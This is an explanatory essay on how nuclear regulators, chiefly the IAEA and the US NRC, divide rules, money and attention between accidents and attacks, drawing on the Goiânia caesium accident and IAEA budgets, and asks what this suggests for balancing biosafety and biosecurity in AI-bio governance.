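# How nuclear and cyber governance divide attention between accidents and attacks, and what that suggests for AI biosecurity

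## Accidents, attacks and the claim about AI biosecurity

Nuclear plants, hospitals, computer networks and biological laboratories can all do harm through accidents or attacks. For example, a faulty software update or a criminal gang can shut down a hospital's computers. An accident is a harmful event that nobody intended, with causes such as equipment failure, human error or natural events. An attack is a harmful event, or an attempt at one, that somebody intended, such as theft, sabotage or intrusion. Safety is protection against accidents, and security is protection against attacks. Because rules, money and attention are limited, every field that handles something dangerous divides them between the two, whether or not anyone plans the split.

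The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes nuclear safety standards and security guidance for its member states, defines both terms in its 2022 *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary*. Nuclear safety means maintaining proper operating conditions, preventing accidents and mitigating their consequences, to protect people and the environment from undue radiation risks. An accident is "any unintended event" whose actual or potential consequences are not negligible. Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts" that involve radioactive material or the places that hold it. The IAEA's *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, by two of its advisory groups, one for safety and one for security, distinguishes the two by cause. Accidents start with outside events, malfunctioning equipment, thin safety margins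 and unintentional human failings, while security events start with a person who wants to cause disruption, damage or ill health.

So intent separates safety from security, though not perfectly. The IAEA glossary states that there is no exact distinction between the two. It defines security as concerning intentional actions that could cause harm, and safety as concerning harm from radiation "whatever the cause". Read literally, this makes safety the larger category, and a saboteur's release of radiation would fall under both. The narrower sense, in which safety covers only unintended harm, is easier to apply to other fields.

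In biology, biosafety means measures against accidental exposure to, or release of, dangerous biological material. Biosecurity means measures against the theft, diversion or deliberate misuse of dangerous biological material or knowledge. EU CBRN CoE (2024), a European Union programme on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, makes the same distinction between unintentional release and theft, misuse or intended release. The World Health Organization's laboratory guidance on biosecurity also covers accidents. According to Health Policy Watch's *Biosecurity Guide Warns of Risks from AI, Cyber-attacks and Amateur Experiments*, it aims to prevent "intentional or accidental unauthorized access" to biological material, as well as its loss, theft, misuse, diversion or release. Under that wording, accidentally losing a vial is a biosecurity failure.

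### The caesium source at Goiânia

A case in Brazil shows how hard it can be to separate accidents from attacks. Around the end of 1985, a private radiotherapy clinic in Goiânia, a city of about a million people, moved to new premises. It took one treatment machine and left another behind with 93 grams of highly radioactive caesium chloride still inside. Ownership of the contents was in dispute. The licence made a physicist and a physician jointly responsible for reporting any such change to the national nuclear commission, but the commission never received proper notice. Demolition crews pulled down most of the clinic but left the treatment rooms standing, derelict and open.

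The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) reconstructs what followed almost day by day. In September 1987 two men heard rumours of valuable equipment in the ruin. They used simple tools to remove the steel assembly that held the source from the machine, and took it home in a wheelbarrow. By 13 September both were vomiting, which they blamed on something they had eaten. One of them kept working on the assembly and punctured the capsule's one-millimetre window with a screwdriver. He scooped out some of the contents and tried to light them, thinking they might be gunpowder.

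On 18 September the pieces went to a junkyard. Its manager noticed a blue glow that night and took the capsule indoors, where friends and relatives came to look at it. Some took home fragments the size of rice grains, and some daubed the powder on their skin like carnival glitter. When people fell ill, doctors diagnosed allergic reactions and tropical disease. On 28 September the manager's wife, convinced that the powder was making everyone ill, took the bagged remnants by bus to the public health office. A visiting physicist came the next morning with a borrowed radiation meter, in time to stop the fire brigade from throwing the remnants into a river.

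Four people died: the manager's wife, two of his employees and his six-year-old niece, who had handled the fragments while eating. None of the four had taken the source from the clinic. Monitoring teams checked about 112,000 people and found contamination on or inside 249 of them. The clean-up crews demolished seven houses and filled a storage site with 3,500 cubic metres of radioactive waste.

Nobody involved at Goiânia meant to irradiate anyone, so it was an accident by the test of intended harm, and officials classified it as one. The IAEA's public scale for ranking events, called INES, runs up to 7, the rating for Chernobyl. IAEA slides list Goiânia at level 5, the same as Three Mile Island. That rating implies a judgement about motive, because the IAEA reserves INES for the safety side of events and does not use it to rate malicious acts meant to expose people to radiation.

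The case for classifying the event under security is nearly as good. The two men deliberately took a source that was not theirs, which fits the glossary's definition of nuclear security because that definition covers intentional unauthorised acts and does not require an intent to harm. The revised Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources, which the agency's director general put to its board in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear, Radiation and Transport Safety* (2003), defines security as preventing unauthorised access, damage, loss, theft or transfer, and does not require malice either. The investigators also wrote in 1988 that the people licensed to hold a source are responsible for its "security".

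Part of the explanation is that the meaning of "security" has changed. According to the IAEA's *Security of radioactive sources* (2003), source security before 11 September 2001 largely meant keeping out unqualified people who got in by mistake and thieves who wanted money. After that date, the agency also had to consider people who seek out a source in order to harm others with it. The same guidance mentions that in 1995 Chechens placed a container of caesium-137 in a Moscow park, but the material never dispersed. That case involved intent without a release, the opposite of the Goiânia accident, which involved the same isotope.

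Goiânia is best described as an accident that better security, such as a lock, a guard or periodic checks that the source was still at its licensed location, would probably have prevented. The 2003 guidance concludes more generally that security is "a prerequisite for safety". Specialists use the term "safety-security interface" for the points where a measure taken for one helps or hinders the other. Biology has such points too. If a laboratory closed and left behind a freezer of pathogen samples, and somebody took the freezer to sell, people would again disagree about whether to classify the incident under safety or security.

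### The claim

The claim about AI biosecurity is that work on AI and biology has concentrated on malicious misuse, especially by people who would use an AI system to help make and release a pathogen, and has given much less attention to accidents. The claim is also that nuclear and cyber experience suggests neglecting accidents has serious consequences.

A recent source for the description in the claim is *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It also accepts that misuse, though rarer than laboratory accidents, is often more severe, so a field that spends most of its effort on misuse may be dividing its attention sensibly. To show that the field neglects accidents, one has to show that moving some effort from attacks to accidents would prevent more harm than it would allow.

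Reducing accidents does not always require moving effort away from attacks. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) maps two routes to biological harm, one for a malicious actor and one for an accident during legitimate research, and matches policy options to the steps along each. Some safeguards work on both routes and some on only one. If much of what governments do against misuse also reduces accidents, as a lock would have done at Goiânia, then accidents are less neglected than a count of policy papers on bioterrorism would suggest.

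According to the advisory groups, more effort goes into the IAEA's safety standards than into its security guidance, although the groups consider the two equally valuable. If nuclear governance as a whole leaned towards accidents, its history is mainly evidence about the consequences of preparing late for attackers. That history could still support a general warning against lopsided attention, but it would be weaker support for the specific warning that AI biosecurity needs.

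### What "emphasis" can mean

A field's emphasis on accidents or attacks can be measured by its binding rules against each, the money or staff it devotes to each, the incidents its reporting systems collect, or the events it investigates in depth. These measures often give different results.

Goiânia is an example. Brazil had demanding rules on paper. The nuclear commission reviewed the plans for a new radiotherapy facility, inspected it before granting a licence, and required the operator to report any material change, such as a plan to move or dispose of a source. State health secretaries were responsible for later inspections, and the IAEA investigators found that the states differed in how far they carried them out. Someone who counted only legal duties would conclude that Brazil took stray sources seriously, and would miss these differences in inspection.

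Spending is also hard to divide between safety and security because some measures serve both. A locked store keeps out thieves and passers-by alike, so an accountant has to assign its cost to one category or split it more or less arbitrarily. Annual budgets can make security's share of spending look larger than it is, because much safety spending goes into things a plant buys once, such as thicker walls and spare pumps, while guards draw wages every year. Staff numbers are hard to divide too, since one person often does both jobs. The physicist and the physician on the Goiânia licence were responsible for both the proper use of the source and its whereabouts.

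The design of a reporting system determines which events it records. INES excludes malicious acts. The IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* collects cases of radioactive material outside regulatory control, whatever the motive, and sorts them by how likely they are to be linked to trafficking or malicious use. Its records begin in 1993, so it does not cover Goiânia, but a similar theft today would probably appear in both systems, as a serious accident on INES and as an incident with no likely malicious link in the ITDB. Such thefts are still familiar. The American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) notes that devices containing radioactive sources can look valuable as scrap. States also keep their security arrangements confidential, so public records are likely to understate the work done to protect against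 attackers.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Laws and budgets record what legislators and managers chose to require and pay for, so they are good evidence of priorities but poor evidence of results. In Goiânia, for example, a reporting duty existed but was not followed.

Incident counts show how often events occur, within the limits of what people report and how they label it. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that intent is undetermined for 24% of the incidents in the agency's database, so those cannot be classed as accidental or deliberate. Counts also give equal weight to events of unequal severity. A cobalt source went astray in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, in 1983 in a way strikingly similar to the Goiânia accident. Unlike Goiânia, it killed nobody, but a plain tally counts each as one event.

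Investigations of single cases provide the best evidence about causes. Only an inquiry like the one in Brazil could establish that the failure began with an unreported move almost two years before the theft. But inquiries have gaps too. The IAEA team pieced the chronology together from interviews that differed on small points, and the circumstances in which the clinic abandoned its machine were still before the courts when the team wrote. Events that cause serious harm are also more likely to get an inquiry. An international panel came to Goiânia because four people had died. An abandoned source that a caretaker finds in time, or a plot that police break up early, leaves much less to study.

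Risk models show what follows from a set of assumptions, which is useful mostly for finding out which assumptions matter. As an invented example, suppose that accidents happen ten times a year and do one unit of harm each, while attacks happen once in a hundred years and do a thousand units each. Accidents are then a thousand times as frequent as attacks, but both do an average of ten units of harm a year. If the true rate of attacks were once in fifty years, they would do twice as much harm as accidents, and if it were once in two hundred years, they would do half as much.

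Experience would do little to distinguish these cases. If attacks arrive independently at a constant rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*). The chance of thirty years without an attack is then 55% if attacks average one in fifty years, 74% at one in a hundred and 86% at one in two hundred, so such a record would be unsurprising at any of these rates. The rate would also not be constant if attackers learned from one another. Even if we knew the rate, we would not know how much harm the next pound spent on accidents or attacks would prevent, and a charge of neglect depends on that.

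## How the IAEA built nuclear security beside nuclear safety

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked on both accidents and attacks for decades, and its treaties, guidance, committees and budgets show how it divided its effort. Security came second at the IAEA, whereas the complaint about AI biosecurity is that accidents do. Governments had already agreed on four nuclear safety treaties by the time the agency opened a security office.

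The IAEA's statute, which took effect in 1957, makes the agency responsible for developing safety standards. It also requires the agency to check, through inspections called safeguards, that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to military use. It has no equivalent clause on security. In a 2023 joint report, the agency's safety and security advisory groups argue that the statute's wording leaves room for security work. They also mention an early debate, since settled, about whether such work belonged in the agency's programme.

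### Treaties after Chernobyl

For nearly thirty years, no treaty backed the IAEA's safety standards. Governments regarded the safety of their reactors as their own affair until the Chernobyl accident of 1986 spread radioactive material far beyond the Soviet Union. They then agreed on two conventions in less than a year. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident took effect in 1986, and a companion treaty on assistance in an emergency took effect in 1987. In 1994 governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which commits countries with land-based civil nuclear power plants to a high level of safety. It took effect in 1996. A fourth treaty, on the safety of spent fuel and radioactive waste, dates from 1997 and took effect in 2001.

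These treaties bind governments fairly lightly. The parties meet periodically to review progress, but the agency can send a team to review safety or security only when a state asks for one. It has a legal right to inspect only under safeguards agreements.

The agency was also slow to change its structure. According to the IAEA's history of its safety department, nuclear safety used to be a division of the Department of Nuclear Energy. The agency restructured that division in November 1989 to cover more topics, but did not give safety its own department until 1996, ten years after Chernobyl.

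The Fukushima accident of 2011 set off another round of safety work. That September the member states endorsed an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety covering twelve areas, including safety assessments of power plants, outside reviews and stronger national regulators. In 2015 the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety adopted the Vienna Declaration. Under it, designers of new plants should aim to prevent accidents and, if one happens, to avoid early or very large releases of radiation. Operators should regularly reassess old plants and make reasonably practicable improvements, and national rules should take account of the IAEA's standards. The agency had already been running a security programme for about a decade when the accident happened, so the arrival of security did not stop safety work from growing.

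### Theft first, sabotage later

Governments worried about attackers from the beginning, but mostly about thieves who could turn highly enriched uranium or plutonium into a bomb. The agreements under which countries shared nuclear technology therefore required them to guard such material. Each state handled the details itself, and since no state wanted to publish its arrangements, there was little international discussion of them.

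In March 1972, the IAEA published its first recommendations on physical protection, such as guards, fences and alarms. It issued an updated version, INFCIRC/225, in 1975. That version covered only the theft of nuclear material in use, storage or transport, and its recovery. It left out the sabotage of reactors, although a sabotaged reactor could release as much radiation as one that failed by accident. The fifth revision, published in 2011, covers sabotage as well as theft.

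The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which came into force in 1987, set out duties for material in international transport. It also established that states needed to protect material in domestic use and storage, but left open how.

Radioactive sources like the one at Goiânia got even less attention. According to the advisory groups, most specialists regarded strong sources as "self-protected", assuming that ordinary precautions against accidental exposure would also keep everyone else away. That assumption had failed at Goiânia in 1987, when scavengers did not know what they were handling. In *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), the IAEA's safety group, INSAG, wrote that high radiation inside a plant may also fail to deter attackers who are willing to die.

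By the late 1990s, reports of trafficking in nuclear material had convinced governments that the 1987 convention was too weak. But most of the new law came after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which did not target a nuclear site. In 2004, United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 required all states to maintain border controls and police work against smuggling related to weapons of mass destruction. In 2005, governments adopted a convention against nuclear terrorism and an amendment to the 1987 convention. The amendment extends the duty of protection to material inside a country and requires states to protect nuclear facilities from sabotage. Both texts also require states to make certain acts crimes, which the safety treaties do not.

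The terrorism convention came into force in 2007, but the amendment did so only in 2016. Its sabotage duties therefore bound no country for eleven years after its adoption. By contrast, the treaty on notifying accidents was adopted and came into force in the same year, 1986. By September 2021 the 1987 convention had 160 parties and its amendment 123, so 37 countries had accepted the older duties without the newer ones.

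### The programme of 2002

The IAEA had done some security work before 2001. From 1995 it sent teams of experts, on request, to review how states guarded their nuclear sites, and it launched its database on nuclear trafficking the same year. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it built a full programme. In March 2002 the Board of Governors, the 35 states that oversee the agency, approved an action plan with eight areas, ranging from the protection of nuclear material to the detection of smuggling. The agency set up an Office of Nuclear Security to manage the plan and a Nuclear Security Fund to collect voluntary contributions for it. It placed the office inside the safety department, which then became the Department of Nuclear Safety and Security. The office became a division in 2014.

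The main early audit of this programme is *IAEA Has Strengthened Its Safeguards and Nuclear Security Programs* (2005), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines public spending for the US Congress. The GAO found that between 2001 and March 2005 the IAEA arranged more than 100 advisory missions to 43 countries and held almost 80 training courses for about 1,500 people. But the agency had no systematic way to measure what this achieved, so it could not tell its donors how far the missions had improved protection at any site. IAEA officials replied that states were free to ignore the advice, and that the agency had concentrated on winning new requests for missions rather than on following up old ones.

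The agency now works to four-year plans, and it drafted its 2026–2029 plan for submission to the board in September 2025. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) lists 144 training events, 428 pieces of detection equipment lent out and five completed missions to review physical protection in the twelve months to June 2025. The agency tests what trainees know before and after selected courses, and asks them six months later how they have used the training. Measuring what trainees know and do is better than counting missions, but a site could still be easy to attack.

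### Two sets of guidance

The IAEA publishes its safety standards and its security guidance in separate series. Each series runs from fundamental principles to requirements or recommendations and then to detailed guides. Neither is binding on states, although the agency expects them to base their laws on both. The security series began in 2006. Before that, a group of states drafted the recommendations on physical protection and the agency published them.

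The advisory groups compared how the agency produces its safety standards and its security guidance. Five committees work on the safety standards, one each for nuclear safety, radiation, waste, transport and emergencies, and a Commission on Safety Standards oversees them. One committee works on the security guidance. The Board of Governors approves every requirements publication in the safety series. In the security series it approves only the top document, the Nuclear Security Fundamentals, and the head of the department approves the rest.

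The IAEA has also published more on safety than on security. It counted more than 200 safety standards and 42 security publications over the 25 years from 1996, a ratio of about five to one. Part of the gap arose because security guidance started later. It was published in only fifteen of those years, so the ratio of yearly rates was roughly three to one. The security series had grown to 46 publications by the end of 2024.

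Some of this has reasons other than neglect. Safety covers more subjects, including medical radiation and waste, so it can reasonably have more committees. States keep their guarding arrangements confidential, so some of what security staff know will never reach an international guide. An official can also approve a document faster than a board of 35 governments can, although board approval carries political weight because it means that governments have accepted the text. The advisory groups acknowledged that the greater effort behind the safety standards might reflect "different challenges", and suggested that considering risk might give a better balance.

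In 2010 INSAG, the IAEA's advisory group on nuclear safety, described the security regime for nuclear power plants as "far less developed than the safety regime" and the agency's security guidance as sparse by comparison. As a safety group, it had no obvious interest in exaggerating the weakness of security. It also proposed dividing effort on the principle that the acceptable risk is presumably the same whether an accident or an attack starts the event. If so, a regulator should not accept a higher chance of a radiation release from sabotage than from a broken pipe, or the reverse.

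INSAG also described how safety and security measures help and hinder each other at a plant. The thick containment building around a reactor holds radiation in after an accident and also keeps attackers out. But barriers that slow intruders can also slow staff who are responding to an emergency or trying to get out, and guards' firing positions can put safety equipment in their line of fire. Separate safety and security committees can each write sound guidance and still miss such conflicts, which is the practical reason for bringing the two series together.

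A joint task force that began work in April 2009 concluded that safety and security were equally important. It outlined a long-term vision in which the agency's safety and security series would merge under a single Commission on Safety and Security Standards. The agency created the security committee and a procedure for checking drafts in either series for conflicts with the other, but it did not merge the series. By 2023 the advisory groups were still recommending a long-term strategy for moving towards one comprehensive set of standards. They rejected the idea that merging the top documents would be simple, because the security text sets out what a state's system must contain, while the safety text sets out principles.

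Since then the agency has made small changes. The security committee held a joint session with the radiation and transport safety committees in 2024 and reviews draft safety standards that touch on security. The agency is writing its first joint guide on the safety-security interface, which it plans to publish as both a safety guide and a security guide. It is also revising the Nuclear Security Fundamentals and the three sets of recommendations beneath them, but is keeping them as a separate series.

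### Regular money and voluntary money

Member states' annual dues pay for the agency's regular budget. States can also give money voluntarily, usually for work they care about, and security has depended on voluntary money from the start. In April 2002 the agency estimated that its security programme would need about $32 million a year: $12 million for advisory missions and other activities, and $20 million for equipment such as radiation detectors at borders. The board agreed to seek voluntary funding only for the missions and other activities. The GAO reported that the agency then had to ask individual countries for equipment when its missions found urgent gaps.

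By mid-May 2005, 26 countries, the European Union and one non-governmental organisation had given the Nuclear Security Fund about $36.7 million. Voluntary contributions made up about 89% of the money for security, and the regular budget supplied the other 11%, or $1.35 million. This implies a total of a little over $12 million for the programme, which is close to the estimate for missions and activities without the equipment.

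Donors attached conditions to almost all of their contributions. The agency could spend only 2% of the money as it saw fit in 2002, and only 5% in 2003. Some countries gave money specifically for Russia and other former Soviet states, which the agency could not move to Southeast Asia or Latin America. Some parts of the action plan received far more than their budgets while others received less. Of the money pledged from 2002 to 2004, 30% did not arrive in the year it was pledged. According to US officials, the agency's rules did not allow it to pay permanent staff out of voluntary funds, so it relied on experts whose salaries governments paid.

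This arrangement probably arose from limits on the regular budget. Carlson and Tilemann (2026), in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, describe how a group of large contributors imposed "zero real growth" on United Nations bodies from the 1980s, and later "zero nominal growth", under which inflation shrinks a budget in real terms every year. Governments that cared about a programme then paid for it separately. This account fits the GAO's figures, which show that in 2004 the safeguards budget rose for the first time in twenty years, apart from adjustments for inflation and salaries. Paying for a new security programme out of dues in 2002 would have meant taking money from something else or persuading governments to pay more.

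The pattern has lasted. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) lists three amounts for each IAEA programme: regular funding, work labelled "unfunded", and technical cooperation, which pays for projects in member states from outside the regular budget. The agency still has to find donors for the "unfunded" work, so those amounts are targets rather than money received. The amounts for 2026, in millions of euros, are as follows.

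| Programme | Regular budget | "Unfunded" | Technical cooperation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of nuclear installations | 12.2 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 28.4 |
| Radiation and transport safety | 8.8 | 4.5 | 11.8 | 25.1 |
| Radioactive waste and environmental safety | 4.4 | 2.6 | 10.9 | 17.8 |
| *Three safety programmes together* | *25.3* | *15.1* | *30.9* | *71.3* |
| Emergency preparedness and response | 5.1 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 9.6 |
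| Nuclear security | 7.3 | 43.0 | 0 | 50.3 |

Security's share of the IAEA's combined safety and security funding depends on which money is counted. Leaving out emergency work, which deals with radiation releases whatever their cause, security receives 22% of the regular budget for the two. Its share rises to 55% when the money the agency hopes to raise is included, and falls to 41% when technical cooperation is added as well. The 41% figure is probably the fairest, because technical cooperation helps countries with safety much as the Nuclear Security Fund helps them with security. But it assumes that donors will give everything the agency asks for, which amounts to 85% of the security programme and 21% of the three safety programmes.

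Reliance on voluntary money has barely changed in two decades. Voluntary contributions made up 89% of actual funding in 2005 and make up 85% of planned funding for 2026. Over the same period, funding from dues has grown from $1.35 million to €7.3 million, which is more than inflation can account for. If donors pay, the whole programme will have grown to about four times its 2005 size.

Donors still complain about the arrangement and still attach conditions. In March the EU (2026) told the Board of Governors that some parts of the security programme faced a significant funding shortfall. The EU has given nearly €67 million since 2003, about one and a half times what the agency now hopes to raise each year. *119 HRES 1210*, a US House of Representatives resolution in the present Congress, describes the security office as relying "almost exclusively on voluntary funding", which is slightly stronger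 than the agency's own figures support. A recent entry in the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* register records a payment to the Nuclear Security Fund for 2025–2026 and lists specific expected results on small modular reactors, transport security and cyberattacks against nuclear facilities.

Dues are no longer fully dependable either. According to Carlson and Tilemann, the United States and China together owe about 45% of the regular budget and have increasingly paid late. In June 2026, Director General Rafael Grossi warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon. If dues keep arriving late, the safety programmes will lose some of their advantage over security, because they draw more on the regular budget.

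Safeguards complicate the comparison further. They are meant to catch states that secretly divert nuclear material to weapons, so they also guard against deliberate harm, although the IAEA treats them as separate from security. Nuclear verification, the programme that funds them, takes €171.4 million of the 2026 regular budget, or 39% of its operating part. That is nearly seven times the regular funding of the three safety programmes. In 2004 safeguards took a similar share, about 38% of the agency's total budget, according to the GAO. If safeguards count as protection against deliberate harm, the agency spends far more of its regular budget on preventing such harm, chiefly by governments, than on preventing accidents, though its effort against thieves and saboteurs came late.

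### Addition or displacement

Nuclear security seems to have grown mostly without displacing safety. Most of its money came from outside the regular budget, and donors often drew on funds meant for weapons threats. Canada's payment, for example, comes from its Weapon Threat Reduction Program, and the largest early donors were the US Departments of State and Energy. Without a security programme, some of that money might have gone to guarding material in other ways, but it is hard to imagine much of it going to reactor maintenance or waste storage. States also kept making new safety commitments after 2002, including the 2011 action plan and the Vienna Declaration.

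Recent budgets have not shifted money between safety and security. Regular funding for security and for each of the three safety programmes is the same in 2025, 2026 and 2027, to within a euro. The agency's staff proposed a budget that would keep pace with prices, but the member states cut it to zero nominal growth. If prices rise by the forecast 3.8% a year, this will leave the agency about €51 million short over two years, and safety and security would lose the same proportion of their regular funding.

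The figures don't show whether security drew money or attention away from safety. The GAO's audit covered safeguards and security, so it has no safety figure to compare with the 2005 security budget. Even with one, two budgets twenty-one years apart would not show what happened in between. Security's regular funding rose by roughly €6 million while large contributors were holding the total down, so another programme, possibly safety, may have gone without that money. Budgets also do not record how managers spent their time, or how many hours the safety committees spent checking drafts for conflicts with security.

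Some of the spending on security also reduced accidents, though the spending categories don't show this. In the year to June 2025, the agency worked on physical protection at 30 facilities that use or store strong radioactive sources, across twelve states. It also helped remove nine disused sources from one state and was working to remove others. The Goiânia accident began with a source of this kind, and the person most likely to benefit from the work is someone who would otherwise have picked one up by mistake.

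Paying for security with voluntary contributions mostly protected the dues that fund safety, but it left managers unable to plan the security programme with confidence. In May the EU (2026) again called the agency's security work "overly reliant on extra-budgetary funding". The agency hopes to raise €43.0 million for security in 2026. That is almost a tenth of its whole regular budget, and slightly more than the €42.8 million that the budget provides for safety, security and emergency work combined. If governments moved that sum into the regular budget without raising the total, other programmes would have to be cut, and safety would be an obvious candidate. In the same statement the EU warned that repeated zero-growth budgets amount to real cuts, but it agreed to support the next one.

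## What nuclear regulators require against accidents and against attackers

The IAEA mostly advises, while national regulators write binding rules, license nuclear plants and inspect them. Each plant's operator is mainly responsible for meeting the safety and security rules. For accidents, engineers list possible failures and show by analysis that the plant would withstand them. For attacks, the government describes the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, and the operator hires and trains guards to stop them. The main example here is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates both safety and security at American civil nuclear plants.

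### Requirements against accidents

A design-basis accident is one that a nuclear plant is required to withstand, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor. According to the IAEA's safety and security advisory groups, the operator works out which accidents these are and the regulator reviews the selection. The operator must show that none of them would have unacceptable radiological effects inside or outside the plant. Its analysis must use conservative assumptions, so where engineers are unsure of a value, they choose one that makes the predicted outcome worse.

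Designers must also consider some more severe accidents. They can use best estimates instead of conservative assumptions for these, but any release of radioactive material must stay within limits. Beyond that, protecting the public may depend on the government's emergency response outside the plant.

Regulators also expect defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, so that one failure does not cause harm. The layers prevent abnormal events, detect them early, limit the damage and provide for emergencies if the other layers fail. The single failure criterion supports this by requiring a plant to have enough spare or alternative equipment to keep its safety functions working when one set fails.

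Probabilistic safety assessment estimates how often combinations of failures would lead to serious damage. Suppose, for example, that a plant loses its grid connection once every twenty years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in fifty. If the generators fail independently, both fail one time in 2,500, and the plant loses all power about once in 50,000 years. If instead one in ten of each generator's failures has a cause that disables both, such as a flood or contaminated fuel, both fail about one time in 430, and the plant loses all power about once in 8,600 years. Analysts repeat this for many sequences of events and add up the results to see which weaknesses matter most.

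The method is harder to use for attacks. A saboteur would try to disable both generators at once, so their failures would not be independent, and there is no good record of how often saboteurs try. The IAEA's safety group, INSAG, noted in 2010 that analysts usually identify security risks without estimating probabilities because they lack a workable technique. By 2023 the advisory groups thought that parts of the method were becoming useful for security but that it needed more work. Regulators can estimate the risk from accidents but have no comparable figure for attacks, so INSAG's principle of equal acceptable risk is hard to apply.

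### Requirements against attackers

The design-basis threat is the official description of the attackers a nuclear site must be able to defeat. It includes their number, their weapons and explosives, what they know about the site and whether they have inside help. The government writes it because it has intelligence that operators lack. The NRC has one design-basis threat for sabotage that would release radiation and another for the theft or diversion of nuclear material. Both focus on attackers who do not work for a state.

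An operator may be required to defend its plant only against the design-basis threat, with the state responsible for anything stronger. The definition of that threat therefore also determines how much of the defence the plant's owner pays for. If it describes a stronger attacker, the company has to employ more guards and less is left to the police and the army.

Operators use safety analysis to decide what to protect. They identify the equipment whose sabotage could lead to an unacceptable release and put it in "vital areas", which have an extra layer of detection, access control and delay. The NRC uses the term "target set" for a combination of equipment and operator actions that would probably lead to significant core damage if attackers disabled all the equipment and prevented all the actions. Guards can therefore stop an attack by protecting at least one item in each set. Spare equipment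 installed in case of accidents makes their job easier, because attackers have to disable it too.

Plants test their guards in force-on-force exercises, in which a team of mock attackers tries to defeat the site's defences. Each year, US rules require every guard to take part in one of these exercises and every plant to hold four smaller tactical drills. The NRC has led some exercises itself. The exercises test guards directly, but only against attackers that the organisers have thought of and can imitate safely.

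### Tighter US rules after 2001, and looser ones now

According to the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), the existing American reactor fleet "was built without accounting for security during the initial design phase", so owners had to add much of their protection later. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC issued security orders to plants, including one in 2002 on coping with the loss of large areas of a plant. The NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) turned the orders into general rules and added new ones. *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* (eCFR) gave plants until 31 March 2010 to comply. Each plant needed NRC-approved plans for physical security, guard training, responses to attacks and cybersecurity.

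Many of the rules were specific. Plants needed at least ten armed responders, for example, and guards had to complete 40 hours of on-the-job training. The NRC also required designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a crash by a large commercial aircraft. This requirement dealt with an attack through engineering, much as regulators deal with accidents.

The tightening left a gap for nuclear material of moderate strategic significance, known as Category II. The security rules for this material date from 1979 and did not cover vulnerabilities that studies found after 2001. The NRC issued orders to fuel facilities that held either more or less sensitive material, but the only holders of Category II material at the time were non-power reactors, such as research reactors. For those reactors, the NRC documented extra precautions in letters in 2002 and 2003, but it never developed additional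 measures specific to Category II.

The NRC is now loosening many of its security requirements. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to revise its security rules to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". On 3 April 2026 the commissioners approved a new inspection programme that will use about half the previous resources, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC will stop leading force-on-force exercises by 2028 and will then observe while plants run them.

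In June the NRC proposed rule changes that would drop the minimum of ten armed responders and let each plant work out how many it needs against the design-basis threat. Plants could rely on police or other outside forces for some of their armed response, or for all of it with the commission's prior approval. Tactical drills would fall from four a year to two. Each guard would have to join a force-on-force exercise only once every three years, although every plant would still hold at least one full exercise a year. The proposal would also set new standards for Category II material to fill the gap left after 2001.

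The NRC's chairman, Ho K. Nieh, defended the proposal in the agency's announcement, arguing that the old rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". The Union of Concerned Scientists warned in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the changes would make attacks that cause meltdowns more likely to succeed, and said the aim was to save reactor owners money. The NRC estimates that the package, which also relaxes drug-testing rules, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, almost all of it for the industry.

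The NRC argues for fewer exercises on the grounds that plants have mature training programmes, which have consistently shown that guards keep their skills. This is better evidence than the absence of attacks, but some of it comes from the exercises the NRC wants to cut back or hand over to the plants. After such a change, the commission would probably take longer to find out if guards' performance declined.

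The security proposal was not yet final at the end of October 2026. The commission had just finished a licensing rule, which *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) describes as its first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order. Safety rules are changing too. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal to rewrite reactor licensing. So the NRC is not simply moving its attention from attacks back to accidents.

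Some of the changes tie security more closely to design. Part 53, a new set of licensing rules, lets designers use risk analyses to determine both safety and security requirements, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026). Under the June proposal, a plant could skip some staff checks, such as psychological assessments, if it showed that attackers would have no achievable target set even without guards or operators to stop them. That would give designers a reason to build reactors that are hard to damage, whether by accident or on purpose.

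### When safety and security measures conflict

Many conflicts between safety and security are about access. INSAG notes that security barriers can keep out outside fire crews and slow the plant's own staff, and that heavy bunkering can make routine maintenance harder. Natha (2022), in *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security Interface Workshop*, training slides from the US Sandia National Laboratories, points out that security calls for few access points while safety requires emergency exits. Natha also asks how guards would know that a fire was not a diversion, or that an ambulance at the gate was not carrying attackers, since searching the ambulance may delay treatment. Natha suggests that sites consider contacting emergency crews before they arrive and sending an escort vehicle with them.

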